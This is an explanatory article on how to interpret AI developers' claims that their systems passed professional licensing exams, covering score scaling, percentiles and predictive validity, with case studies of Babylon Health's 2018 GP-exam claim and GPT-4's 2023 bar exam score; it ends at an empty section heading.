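# What people infer when AI developers report professional exam scores

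## What licensing exam scores measure in people and in language models

A licensing exam is a test that people must pass, along with meeting other requirements, before they may practise a profession such as law or medicine. Since 2018, several companies that build AI systems have announced that one of their systems passed such an exam. Most of the later announcements concern large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next word and can then answer questions. Most readers know roughly what a person goes through to pass the bar, so a pass seems to show how well the system would do in a law office. How much it does show depends on what the exams contain and why people trust the scores.

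### The exams

In American law, the licensing exam is usually the Uniform Bar Examination (UBE), coordinated by the nonprofit National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE). According to The Bar Examiner's *The Uniform Bar Examination (UBE)*, 41 jurisdictions used it in 2025. Half of the score comes from 200 multiple-choice questions answered over six hours, 30% from six half-hour essays, and 20% from two 90-minute performance tasks. The performance tasks are the part of the exam closest to legal work. Candidates draft a document using a file of materials they are given, so memory of the law matters little.

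The NextGen UBE is starting to replace the existing bar exam, so anyone who claims that a system "passed the bar exam" now needs to specify which exam. Ten jurisdictions gave the new exam in July 2026, and NCBE (2026) describes it as an integrated exam with a single score between 500 and 750.

Doctors in the United States take the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) in three steps. Step 1 covers the sciences behind medicine. Step 2 Clinical Knowledge (Step 2 CK) covers what a doctor needs to treat patients under supervision, and Step 3 covers what a doctor needs to work unsupervised (USMLE, 2024). Step 1 consists of 280 multiple-choice questions and Step 2 CK of 316 (USMLE, *Test Delivery Software Updates for Step 2 CK and Step 1*, 2026). Step 3 takes two days. It has 412 multiple-choice questions and 13 or 14 case simulations, in which the candidate manages a patient on a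 computer (USMLE, 2026).

Developers seldom test a model on a live form of the USMLE. They mostly use MedQA, a public benchmark of multiple-choice questions in the style of the exam. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI models. MedQA has nothing like the Step 3 simulations, and its score is the percentage of questions the model got right.

### From right answers to a percentile

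That percentage is a raw score. Raw scores are hard to compare across sittings because one set of questions is always a little harder than another. Examiners therefore convert raw scores to scaled scores. A statistical procedure called equating adjusts for the difference in difficulty, so that a given scaled score has the same meaning at every sitting. UBE scores go up to 400, and Step 2 CK and Step 3 scores range from 1 to 300.

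A pass mark is the minimum score that an authority accepts. Each UBE jurisdiction sets its own, so in 2025 a score of 265 was enough to pass in Minnesota but not in Texas. The current pass marks for Step 2 CK and Step 3 are 218 and 200, according to USMLE's *Examination Results and Scoring*, while Step 1 has been reported only as pass or fail since January 2022. Candidates typically need to answer about 60% of the questions correctly, though USMLE's *Scores and Transcripts* adds that the percentage varies from form to form. Developers often compare a MedQA percentage with that 60% and call the result a pass. The comparison is loose because MedQA is not a form of any Step and its scores are not equated.

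A percentile is the share of a stated comparison group that scored lower, so the same score can have different percentiles in different groups. In The Bar Examiner's score distributions for 2025, a Uniform Bar Examination score of 300 was higher than about 91% of scores in February and about 62% in July. The two groups differed in how many people were retaking the exam. The Bar Examiner's *2025 Statistics Snapshot* (2026) shows that 61% of all February bar candidates were repeating it, compared with 19% in July. The dispute over the percentile that OpenAI reported for its model GPT-4 in 2023 was largely about the choice of comparison group.

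A pass alone gives little information about how a candidate ranks against others. On Step 2 CK, the current pass mark of 218 falls between the 2nd and 4th percentiles of first-time candidates from accredited US and Canadian medical schools, according to the USMLE table for 2021 to 2024. Bar exam pass marks fall at higher percentiles, with between 23% and 30% of July 2025 candidates scoring below the 260 to 270 that jurisdictions required. So "passed the medical licensing exam" can describe a score that nearly every American medical student would beat. A score in the high 90s on MedQA is a very different result from a bare pass. Small differences in score mean little, because the standard error on Step 2 CK is about 5 points, the amount a candidate's score would typically vary on another set of similar questions.

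### From a score to competence

Clients want to know whether a lawyer will do good work, and inferring that from a score on the 200 questions takes several steps, each of which can fail.

Exam questions have to represent the knowledge being tested. No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing AI?* quotes the assessment scholar Daniel Koretz, who calls test scores "a small sample of behavior", useful only if they support conclusions about something larger. A candidate who gets 75% on unseen questions would probably get about 75% on another set from the same syllabus. If they had seen the questions beforehand, their score would support no conclusion about their knowledge of the syllabus.

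Licensing exams also depend on a link between the knowledge they test and the skills they leave out. Merritt, Curcio and Kaufman, in *Enhancing the Validity and Fairness of Lawyer Licensing*, point out that a two-day written exam cannot test whether someone can counsel a client, investigate facts or negotiate with an adversary. Examiners can accept this because people tend to develop other skills as they learn the law. Someone who knows the law of evidence has usually spent three years in law school, read hundreds of cases, argued about them with other people and perhaps worked in a legal clinic.

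Finally, the skills have to produce good practice, which depends on the workplace as well as the person. A capable doctor in a badly run hospital will lose patients they would have saved in a well-run one.

Licensing authorities do not rely on this chain alone. *July bar exam pass rate nearly 80%* (Boleman, 2025) reports that 19 of the 611 people who sat the Virginia bar exam in July 2025 passed but could not yet practise because they had not met other admission requirements. The Florida Board of Governors' *Florida Board of Bar Examiners Releases July 2025 General Bar Examination Results* (2025) calls passing the exam "but one step" towards admission. Applicants for the bar also go through character checks. New doctors need a medical degree, and then spend years treating patients under the supervision of senior colleagues. After that, patients or clients can sue members of either profession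 for their mistakes, and the authority that gave the licence can take it away. The exam can be a partial test because these other safeguards exist. When a developer reports that a model reached the pass mark, none of them accompany the score.

### How well the scores predict practice in people

Predictive validity is the degree to which a test score predicts later performance outside the test. There is decent evidence that medical licensing exam scores predict later performance, though the effects are modest.

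Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, linked the scores of 1,744 Pennsylvania doctors to 150,907 patients hospitalized with one of five conditions, including heart failure, pneumonia and stroke. They averaged each doctor's scores on the three Steps and adjusted for factors including the patient's age and other illnesses. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% lower odds of the patient dying in hospital (95% confidence interval 1% to 11%). About 2.7% of the patients died, so this is roughly one and a half fewer deaths per thousand patients. Differences between doctors accounted for about 5% of the variation in the likelihood of death, and differences between hospitals for 12%.

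The work came from the National Board of Medical Examiners, which co-sponsors the exam, and it reuses data from an earlier analysis with a very similar result, so the two are not independent confirmations. But the true link is probably stronger than 6%, because people who never passed all three Steps never became doctors and are missing from the data. Excluding low scorers, which statisticians call range restriction, usually weakens the measured association.

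*Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024), a larger American study, followed 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors through 455,120 hospital stays. It compared patient outcomes with the doctors' scores on the exam that internal medicine specialists take after residency, the period of supervised hospital training. Patients of doctors in the top quarter on the exam had a 7-day death rate 8.0% lower than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter, or about three fewer deaths per thousand stays. By 30 days the gap had narrowed to 3.5%. The ratings that doctors received at the end of residency predicted none of the outcomes. This counts against the assumption that watching a person work must be a better test than a written exam, although it may only mean that these particular ratings are poor at telling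 doctors apart.

Results for other measures are mixed. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* links low marks on two postgraduate exams, one of them the exam for general practitioners, to later disciplinary sanctions. The review *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance* found that, for family doctors in the United States, Step scores were associated with later exam results but not with ratings during residency.

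The evidence for lawyers is thinner and weaker. In Nevada, researchers obtained the first-attempt bar results of 524 recently admitted lawyers and asked supervisors, peers and judges to rate them on 26 skills. For lawyers whose bar scores were one standard deviation higher, judges' ratings were higher by 4% of the five-point scale and supervisors' by 2%, while peers' ratings were no higher. Neither the score nor a first-time pass explained more than 12% of the variation in any group's ratings, which corresponds to a correlation of at most about 0.35. Scores on the exam's performance tasks, which look most like legal work, explained 3% or less.

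The researchers concluded that the exam does not meaningfully predict effective lawyering. That may slightly understate its predictive value. Raters kept to the upper part of the five-point scale (no peer gave less than 2.5), so a shift that looks tiny on the full scale is larger relative to the range of ratings they gave. The lawyers also nominated their own raters, and the sample again excluded people who never passed. Disciplinary records from Tennessee suggest some connection, since lawyers who passed on the second attempt were twice as likely to face discipline as those who passed on the first. But discipline is so rare that it is a crude measure of ordinary competence.

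### What a correlation of 0.4 supports

Suppose, generously for the bar exam, that exam scores and quality of practice correlate at 0.4. Correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. If both quantities are measured in standard deviations from their averages, the best linear prediction is

expected practice = 0.4 × exam score.

If scores follow a bell curve, a candidate one standard deviation above the mean on the exam is at about the 84th percentile. That candidate's expected quality of practice is 0.4 standard deviations above the mean, at about the 66th percentile. The exam accounts for 16% (0.4 squared) of the variation in quality of practice, and about a third of candidates with this score would be below average in their work. The score is therefore weak evidence about any one person, but it is still useful to a licensing authority with thousands of applicants,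 because selecting by score raises the average quality of practice among those licensed.

The 0.4 correlation between exam scores and job performance describes the group of people in which it was measured. Their scores and performance rose and fell together to that extent because they had similar schooling and because whatever made them good at the exam also helped them at work. The correlation can be different in another group. It is generally smaller among people who have all passed, and it could disappear among people who had bought the answers.

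A language model is not a member of any such group, so there is no reason to treat the number the formula gives for its exam score as an estimate of anything. A model may have learned the rules on contracts from its training text with or without the ability to notice that a client is leaving something out. The human correlation doesn't show which is the case, so the true figure could as easily be well above the formula's answer as below it.

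The proper remedy is to test many models both on the exam and in practice, then compute the correlation between the two results across models. There is some reason to expect that models' scores are related to one another differently than people's are. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analyzed a large collection of models' benchmark results with the statistical methods psychologists use to find the abilities behind people's test scores. The dominant "ability" appeared to be mostly a stand-in for model size. Bigger models did better at nearly everything, and nothing in the human data corresponds to that.

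### Validity, contamination and trust

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. It depends on how the test is used, so an exam can have it for law graduates and lack it for language models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) gives the example of an exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. This does no harm when the candidates are people, but a model that does well on the exam may still go wrong on larger numbers, and its score would not show this. Licensing exams rest on similar assumptions, because exam writers chose questions that separate prepared people from unprepared ones. Different questions may trip up a model, which researchers can check by comparing how models and people do on each question.

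Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. About 38% drew on human exams or other existing material, fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks, and only 53% came with any evidence of construct validity.

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It is like a person seeing the exam in advance, except that it can happen without anyone intending it, since practice questions and their answers circulate widely online. A contaminated score may reflect memory of particular questions rather than knowledge of the syllabus. An uncontaminated score is better evidence of that knowledge, but the model may still lack skills the exam didn't test.

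Readers of an exam announcement need calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how well a system performs a given task. A doctor who ignores a system's correct warnings about drug interactions trusts it too little for that task, while a patient who relies on its assessment of chest pain because it passed a medical exam may be trusting it too much for another.

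## Babylon Health's chatbot and the British GP exam, 2018

On 27 June 2018 the London company Babylon Health announced that its artificial intelligence had scored 81% on questions from the final exam for British family doctors, or general practitioners (GPs). The company said the average pass mark for real doctors over the previous five years was 72%. It presented the result at a livestreamed event in the Royal College of Physicians, along with a second test in which the AI had competed against seven doctors.

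The system was a symptom checker that worked quite differently from a language model. Babylon's own paper on the tests, *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, 2018), describes a network that links diseases to symptoms and risk factors through probabilities. Some probabilities came from data on how common each disease is, and others from doctors' estimates. Users typed a complaint into a chatbot. The system asked the follow-up questions that would do most to confirm or rule out a disease, then listed possible causes and recommended one of six actions, from self-care to calling an ambulance.

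### How Babylon built its version of the exam

The exam is called the MRCGP, after Membership of the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP). Trainees have to complete three parts, which Richard Wakeford, an assessment consultant, describes in the College's statistics for 2017–18. The Applied Knowledge Test (AKT) has 200 questions, a fifth of them on research evidence, law, ethics and administration. In the Clinical Skills Assessment (CSA), trainees hold 13 ten-minute consultations with role players while an examiner grades how they gather information, manage the problem and interact with the patient. The third part is a set of assessments by supervisors during three years of training.

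The RCGP does not publish past papers, so Babylon's staff chose practice questions. They took 15 cases from the College's online self-test to represent the AKT, and 36 from two commercial revision books to represent the CSA. All of them were about diagnosis, so the test did not cover treatment, evidence, law or the handling of patients. It also had no equivalent of the supervisors' assessments.

For the AKT cases, the staff gave the system all the information at once. For the CSA cases, they entered the main complaint and supplied further details only when the system prompted for them. They counted an answer as right if the correct condition was among the system's top three suggestions. By this measure, the system was right in 13 of the 15 AKT cases (86.7%) and 27 of the 36 CSA cases (75.0%).

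The 81% appears to be the plain average of those two percentages. Pooling the cases gives 40 out of 51, or 78%. With so few questions, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 65% to 88%, so the result does not show that the system would stay above 72% on a longer set of similar questions.

Allowing the system three suggestions probably raised its score a lot, and a trainee answering a single-best-answer question gets only one choice. Babylon also tested the system on 30 published cases from an earlier study of symptom checkers, where it ranked the right condition first in 70% of cases and in the top three in 97%. The company gave no first-choice figure for the exam questions, but a similar drop would have taken the score well below 72%.

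UK-trained candidates also went wrong more often in management than in diagnosis in the CSA. According to Wakeford's figures for 2017–18, examiners criticized their management plans in 12% of consultations and their diagnoses in 6%.

### What the 72% was

The 72% figure has been reported as a pass mark, an average mark and a pass rate (the share of candidates who pass). Babylon called it an average pass mark. *Babylon claims its in-app clinical advice is ‘on par’ with GPs*, a report in the GP magazine Pulse, describes it as the average mark of real doctors. A bilingual copy of the press release, Babylon Health's *バビロンのAI、世界の医療で初めて医師と匹敵する精度を達成* (2018), uses "pass mark" in the English text but the Japanese word for "pass rate" in the translation.

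Babylon almost certainly meant a pass mark. A footnote in the English text describes the figure as the average pass mark for the CSA, calculated from RCGP data for 2012 to 2017. Razzaki and colleagues instead call it the average for the entire MRCGP, although the AKT and CSA have separate pass marks. Neither document shows the calculation.

The College's own figures suggest that 72% was, if anything, slightly too high. The AKT pass mark was 132 out of 200 (66%) in January 2013 (RCGP, 2013) and 141 (70.5%) a year later (RCGP, 2014). The CSA is marked out of 117, and its pass mark varies slightly from day to day. Wakeford gives scores only as distances from the pass mark, but the best candidate in 2016–17 scored 35 marks above it, so that day's pass mark was at most 82, or about 70%. The 72% figure also does not match the CSA pass rate, which was close to 78% in each of the three years to 2018.

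An error in this direction would have made Babylon's result look less impressive. But reaching the pass mark is a lower standard than outscoring the typical doctor. In January 2014 the average AKT mark was 75.8%, about five points above the pass mark.

A more basic problem with the comparison is that a pass mark applies only to the questions it was set for. For the AKT, judges estimate how a candidate just good enough to pass would do on each question and add up the estimates, so they would set a different mark for 15 questions about diagnosis. In the CSA, examiners grade the whole consultation, so naming the right disease in 75% of cases is not the same as earning 75% of the marks. The chatbot's score and the pass mark are on different scales, as are a MedQA percentage and the 60% that developers compare it with.

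### The test against seven doctors

The second test was better designed because doctors and the system faced the same kind of case. Two American doctors helped write 100 vignettes, short descriptions of a patient with a particular condition. GPs, some of them Babylon employees, played the patients. The system and seven GPs whom the company had hired for the experiment each questioned these patients, then listed possible conditions and advised how urgently the patient needed care. One of the vignette writers later judged the answers without knowing which were the system's.

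| Measure | Babylon | Doctors' average | Doctors' range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct condition somewhere on the list | 80.0% | 83.9% | 64.1–93.8% |
| Share of listed conditions that were correct | 44.4% | 43.6% | 33.9–56.5% |
| List "okay" or better, according to the judge | 83.0% | 90.4% | 78.2–97.9% |
| Advice at least as urgent as necessary | 97.0% | 93.1% | 88.2–100% |
| Advice neither too urgent nor too relaxed | 90.0% | 90.5% | 85.7–94.1% |

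In the press release, Babylon reported the first row as 80% accuracy for the AI and "64-94%" for the doctors. Six of the seven doctors scored higher than the AI. The range makes the AI look like a middling doctor because the seventh, Doctor B, scored far below the rest.

The results on urgency were more favourable. Overcautious advice counts as safe on the fourth measure, so a system could score 100% by sending everyone to hospital. Babylon's system evidently didn't do this, because it scored almost as well as the doctors on the fifth measure. Two of the company's own GPs judged the system's lists of conditions more harshly, and each found only about half of them acceptable.

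Babylon also announced 98% accuracy on the conditions that GPs see most often, compared with 52% to 99% for doctors. These figures come from the same vignettes, with more weight on the common diseases. A single case can change a weighted score considerably. One doctor's score fell from 81% to 52%, largely because of one missed case of a very common disease.

### The Royal College's objection

The RCGP responded before Babylon had published its paper. Martin Marshall, the College's vice chair, called the claim to have outdone the average MRCGP candidate "dubious". The College pointed out that the questions were revision material and did not necessarily reflect the range or standard of the real exam. Marshall added that no app could do what a GP does, because GPs weigh a patient's other illnesses, medicines and circumstances and depend on a relationship of trust. This second objection is about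 a GP's job, so it would apply even if the chatbot had scored perfectly on the real exam.

Mobasher Butt, Babylon's medical director, told MobiHealthNews that the College was "completely off the mark". He said that the questions had exactly the same format as the MRCGP, that the 72% was the College's own five-year average pass mark, and that Babylon had never claimed an algorithm could do a GP's work. He also accused the College of defending a "financially self-interested status quo".

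The College had an interest in the matter, since it was already criticizing Babylon for attracting simpler patients and leaving complex ones to other practices. Its point about the questions still holds. The test had no role players and accepted three answers, which is hard to reconcile with "exactly the same format." Butt was also an author of the company's paper, in which Razzaki and colleagues conceded that the results did not demonstrate an ability to pass the full exam.

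### From "on par" to "more accurate than a GP"

The central claim in the press release was that the AI could give health advice "on-par with practicing clinicians". A footnote added that the service provided information rather than medical diagnosis. Much of the press went further:

- Reuters (2018) reported that Babylon had given its AI the same tests that doctors sit and had shown that it "could outperform most physicians in assessing symptoms".
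- Jackson (2018), in *'High-performing' cyberdoc puts British GPs on defensive*, wrote for the news agency AFP that Babylon claimed higher marks than "real live doctors". The South China Morning Post ran the agency's story under a headline about a cyberdoctor doing better than human GPs in tests.
- The trade press was divided. The headline of ITPro's *Doctors reject AI chatbot that is 'more accurate than a GP'* at least had the claim in quotation marks, and MobiHealthNews' *Babylon's AI passes mockup of UK's GP exam, goes head-to-head with doctors* made clear that the exam was a mock-up.

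Babylon later told the magazine Undark, for *Medical Advice From a Bot*, that some outlets "may have misinterpreted what was claimed". Reuters certainly did if it was relying on the seven-doctor test, where the system did worse than most of the doctors at identifying the right condition. But the company had made the misreading easy. In its press release, it described the MRCGP as the exam that qualifies GPs for independent practice, said the AI was "sitting the exam for the first time", and put the AI's 81% next to 72% for "real-life doctors". Babylon's founder, Ali Parsa, told Digital Health News, for *Babylon Health says AI abilities 'on par with human doctors'* (2018), that it was incredible that a machine could "pass this with flying colours in its first go". The caveat about the full exam was in the paper's discussion section.

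### What independent reviewers found

Enrico Coiera, a professor of medical informatics in Australia, reviewed the paper within two days. Coiera (2018), in *Paper Review*, praised Babylon for publishing its evaluation but objected to most of the design. A person had to translate each case into terms the system recognized, and may have done some of the clinical thinking in the process. Babylon tested the system only on conditions it covered, which excluded skin problems, pregnancy and childhood illness, whereas the doctors could not skip their weak subjects. The paper included no statistical tests. With Doctor B excluded, the doctors' averages were higher than the system's scores on all three measures of diagnosis.

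Babylon's chief scientist, Saurabh Johri, answered some of these criticisms. Coiera had likened the test to checking a system on its own training data, and Johri replied that the system had never seen the vignettes. If so, the comparison was unfair, though the cases still came from a list of conditions that Babylon knew the system could recognize. Johri later defended keeping Doctor B, a registered GP who saw real patients, and noted that the system performed about as well as two of the other doctors. This defense is also reasonable, but with only seven doctors, any conclusion that depends on one of them is weak.

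In November 2018 Fraser, Coiera and Wong took the criticism to The Lancet. In *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers* (2018), they found no convincing evidence that the system could outperform doctors "in any realistic situation", and thought it might do significantly worse. They were concerned, among other things, that doctors had entered the data, when the app's real users would be members of the public. Johri responded, in Digital Health News' *Review says Babylon’s AI claims lack ‘convincing evidence’* (2018), that the company had never meant to claim superiority to doctors in natural settings and was working on a larger, real-world study.

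Megan Mahoney of Stanford University, who helped write the vignettes and co-authored the paper, told Undark that it was "great for an internal validation study" but that she would never consider bringing such a system into medical practice on that evidence alone.

### The NHS and the company's later history

Patients were already using a Babylon chatbot to check their symptoms. GP at Hand, which offered National Health Service (NHS) patients the chatbot and video appointments, had started in London in autumn 2017 and had more than 50,000 users by the time of the announcement. *Could an app replace your GP?* (Forsdick, 2018) reported that Babylon had 1.4 million UK users in October 2018, by the company's count, and that the health secretary, Matt Hancock, was one of them.

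However, they were not using the system that had taken the test. Razzaki and colleagues noted in June 2018 that Babylon had not yet released that version. The company's next accuracy announcement, in August 2020, was also about an algorithm that it said was not yet in its public app (Babylon Health, 2020).

The quality of the public version mattered because it advised people on whether to seek care. In slides for GP at Hand's London launch, Babylon Health reported that 40% of chatbot conversations ended with advice to manage the problem oneself, about three times the rate of the NHS telephone line. Such advice can reduce doctors' workload, but it delays treatment for people who need it. A hospital consultant using the name Dr Murphy tested the chatbot by entering the same symptoms, sudden chest pain and nausea, for a man and a woman who were both 59-year-old smokers. It suggested depression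 or a panic attack for the woman, but for the man it also raised serious heart problems and advised emergency care. Babylon acknowledged that bias in health care was an issue but defended the symptom checker's performance. SmartHealth reported that the company conceded "genuine errors in our AI" on a later broadcast.

*A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors* (Baker, Perov and colleagues, 2020) later reported the seven-doctor test in a peer-reviewed journal, with confidence intervals added and without the MRCGP results. The interval for the doctors' average rate of finding the right condition, 76% to 92%, includes the system's 80%. This is consistent with Babylon's description of the two as comparable, but the interval is wide enough that the system could also be clearly worse than the average doctor.

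Babylon kept growing after the dispute, and by the time of Undark's investigation it had about 1,500 employees, a valuation of more than $2 billion and the fifth-largest GP practice in the NHS. Digital Health News reported that in 2023 Babylon sought a buyer for its UK business and two of its American subsidiaries filed for bankruptcy. There is no sign that the 2018 exam claim was related to either event.

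## GPT-4 and the bar exam, 2023

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released the language model GPT-4. OpenAI said GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score "around the top 10% of test takers", while the previous model, GPT-3.5, had scored around the bottom 10%.

GPT-4 probably scored high enough to pass the bar exam. But the top 10% figure holds only in comparison with people who take the exam in February, most of whom have already failed it. The same score is at about the 68th percentile among people who take it in July and about the 62nd among first-time takers.

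### OpenAI's claim

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) names only one exam in its abstract, the bar, and says in the same sentence that GPT-4 was "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios". The trade site insideHPC quoted this caveat but headlined its story *OpenAI Annouces GPT-4, Scores in Top 10% on Bar Exam* (2023).

OpenAI's "GPT-4 Technical Report" listed results for more than 30 exams and coding tests. It gave GPT-4's bar exam score as 298 out of 400, at the "~90th" percentile. The abstract described the score as "around the top 10%", but the introduction described it as "in the top 10%". OpenAI also wrote that its chart used the lower end of each percentile range "to be conservative", so a reader could think the true figure was higher.

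Some other results gave grounds for caution. Half of the bar exam is writing, and GPT-4 did much worse on other writing exams. It scored in the 54th percentile on the writing section of the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school, and between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on a high school exam in English literature. It did no better than GPT-3.5 on either exam.

Outside researchers ran the bar exam for OpenAI, which credited collaborators at Casetext, a legal software company, and at CodeX, Stanford University's center for legal informatics. The researchers were two law professors, Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito, and two people from Casetext. According to LawNext's *GPT Takes the Bar Exam Again* (2023), Casetext had recently launched a legal assistant that ran on GPT-4. Thomson Reuters bought Casetext that August for $650 million, according to *Bar Battle of the Bots* (2025),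 on the lawyers' blog e-Discovery Team. So some of the people testing the model had a commercial interest in a good result. This matters little for multiple-choice questions, which a computer can mark, but more for essays.

### How the researchers ran the exam

*GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) describes all three parts of the test. For the 200 multiple-choice questions, the researchers bought a practice exam compiled from past questions by NCBE, which writes the bar exam. For the six essays and two performance tests, they used the July 2022 exam, the most recent one available.

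GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, averaged over several runs with different prompts and settings. People using NCBE's practice platform averaged 68%. GPT-4 scored from 61% in civil procedure to 88% in contracts, and did worse than the human average in constitutional law and torts. The researchers converted the 75.7% to a scaled score of 157 out of 200.

Two of the four authors, a tenured law professor and a practising attorney, graded the written answers by comparing them with "representative good answers", which are real candidates' answers that state bars publish. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6 on the essays and the same on the performance tests. Most jurisdictions consider a 4 passing. Its best essay, on evidence, got 5.0, and its worst, on civil procedure, got 3.5. Among other mistakes, GPT-4 misapplied the Rule Against Perpetuities, a rule about future interests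 in property that is notorious among law students.

The researchers gave the model one sub-question at a time, with slightly edited wording, because it wrote more detailed answers that way. This gave it an advantage over human candidates, who get the whole question at once and have to decide how much to write about each part.

The written grades became points by simple proportion:

- essays: 4.2/6 × 120 = 84 points
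- performance tests: 4.2/6 × 80 = 56 points
- total with the multiple-choice score: 157 + 84 + 56 = 297 points

OpenAI's score of 298 seems to come from the best-performing prompt on the multiple-choice part, while the researchers used the average. Both totals were well above 273, the highest pass mark in any jurisdiction that used the exam.

Bar examiners scale the written half to the multiple-choice half, so that both have about the same average and spread, whereas the researchers converted grades to points by proportion. An average first-time candidate gets about 144 points on each half, which would require a grade of 4.3 under the researchers' method. The researchers probably gave GPT-4 too few points if real candidates averaged less than 4.3 in July 2022, and too many if they averaged more.

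### Where the 90th percentile came from

The March 2023 draft of *GPT-4 passes bar exam* itself hardly mentions percentiles. The only one for the whole exam is in a footnote, which describes GPT-4's score as "approaching the 90th percentile" on a chart from a recent sitting that the draft doesn't identify. OpenAI cited sources for the percentiles of other exams in an appendix to its report, but none for the bar.

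Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to trace the figure. He explains in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024) that it had no official source, because NCBE did not publish percentiles for the UBE and the states almost never did. The best-known substitutes were charts from Illinois, which published percentiles for its own, similar exam until it adopted the UBE in July 2019.

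A score of 300 is at the 90th percentile on the Illinois chart for February 2019 but at the 70th on the chart for July 2018. The difference comes from the many repeat candidates in February. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. The median score on the Illinois charts was about 264 in February and 282 in July.

Even the July group includes people who have failed before. They make up about 23% of candidates nationally and score about 16 points lower than first-time candidates on the multiple-choice half. Martínez therefore made two more estimates, one for first-time candidates and one for people who pass, whom he calls "qualified attorneys".

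| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

### Calculating the percentiles

No chart exists for first-time candidates, so Martínez assumed that their scores follow a bell curve and estimated its average and spread. NCBE had reported that first-time candidates averaged 143.8 on the multiple-choice half. Because examiners scale the written half to match the multiple-choice half, he doubled that average to get 287.6 for the whole exam.

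He worked out the standard deviation from New York's pass mark and its pass rate for first-timers. If a known share of candidates fall below a known score, the bell curve determines how many standard deviations that score is below the average. He doesn't print the result, but his table of percentiles implies about 34.5. GPT-4's distance from the average is then

(298 − 287.6) / 34.5 ≈ 0.30 standard deviations.

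On a bell curve, about 62% of scores are below that point, which puts GPT-4 at the 62nd percentile.

To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, Martínez removed everyone below 270, the most common pass mark. On the same curve, 69.5% of first-timers score 270 or higher, and 31.3% score between 270 and GPT-4's 298. GPT-4 therefore outscored 45% of the first-timers who passed (31.3 / 69.5).

Martínez gives this last figure as the 48th percentile in the abstract, and many readers have probably seen only that number. He gives it as the 45th in the results section and two of the tables, which agrees with the calculation. The 48 matches the row for a score of 300 in another of his tables, so he may have copied it from there.

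The estimate of GPT-4's percentile among first-time takers is fairly robust. The New York method is rough because it combines a national average with one state's pass rate, but GPT-4 scored so close to the average that the spread of scores makes little difference. GPT-4 would be at the 64th percentile with a standard deviation of 30 and at the 60th with 40. The estimate of its percentile among people who passed depends more on the assumptions. With a pass mark of 260, which some states use, it would rise from the 45th percentile to about the 52nd.

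Any bar exam percentile also has limited meaning because candidates gain almost nothing by scoring above the pass mark. In Alexander (2024), *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez compared this to a military fitness test that requires a seven-minute mile. Someone who finishes in just under seven minutes may be able to run much faster. Likewise, a lawyer who scored 275 might have beaten GPT-4 if there had been any reason to try.

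### Checking the score

The percentiles above all take the 298 for granted. Martínez also tested whether GPT-4 had earned it.

To check the multiple-choice half, he bought the same official questions and ran GPT-4 through them 50 times, using the two original prompts and five settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. GPT-4 averaged 75.6%, almost the same as the original 75.7%, and neither the temperature nor the choice of prompt made a significant difference.

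A larger change in the prompt did affect GPT-4's multiple-choice score. GPT-4 got 70.9% of the questions right when Martínez simply asked it to answer, and 79.5% when he first showed it several sample questions with explained answers. These results correspond to scaled scores of about 150 and 164, or the 64th and 87th percentiles of first-time test takers on that half of the exam. GPT-4 therefore had no single multiple-choice score, and the one OpenAI published was in the middle of the range. If the written score had stayed the same, the better prompt would have brought the total to 304, at about the 68th percentile of first-time test takers.

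GPT-4's score on the written half is much less certain. Official graders follow detailed guidelines for each question and train for the task. Before they start, they all grade the same 30 practice essays without knowing who wrote them, and compare results until they agree. The two authors used no such guidelines and knew they were grading GPT-4. They relied on sample answers from Maryland, whose bar examiners say only that the writers passed, not what grades the answers got.

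Katz and colleagues acknowledged that they could not reproduce the official grading process. They said they debated each grade and tried to be conservative, and that other people who graded some of the answers scored them at least as highly. They called the answers they sent out "blinded samples" in the draft but "selected samples" in the published version, which is a weaker check.

The uncertainty is very unlikely to change the finding that GPT-4 passed. With 157 points from the multiple-choice half, GPT-4 needed 113 from the written half to reach 270. Under the researchers' conversion, that required an average grade of 3.4 on a six-point scale. For GPT-4 to have failed, they would have had to overgrade it by 0.8 points on average. Martínez agrees that the grades would have to be wildly wrong to change the result.

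The percentiles are far more sensitive to the writing grades. Martínez calculated that if GPT-4 deserved nine fewer points for its writing, an average grade of 3.9 instead of 4.2, it would fall from the 42nd percentile of first-time test takers to the 24th on the written half. Two careful graders could easily differ by that much, so the 42nd percentile (and the 15th among people who passed) are rough guesses.

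All of this concerns GPT-4 as of March 2023. Models have improved greatly since then, and today's would very likely do better, but no comparable result on the full exam seems to be public for the most capable general-purpose models of 2025 or 2026. By Martínez's method, a model would need about 332 points to outscore 90% of first-time candidates. It could reach that with the 164 that GPT-4 scored under the better prompt and an average written grade of about 5. Nothing in the dispute suggests that a current model couldn't do this.

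### The researchers' reply

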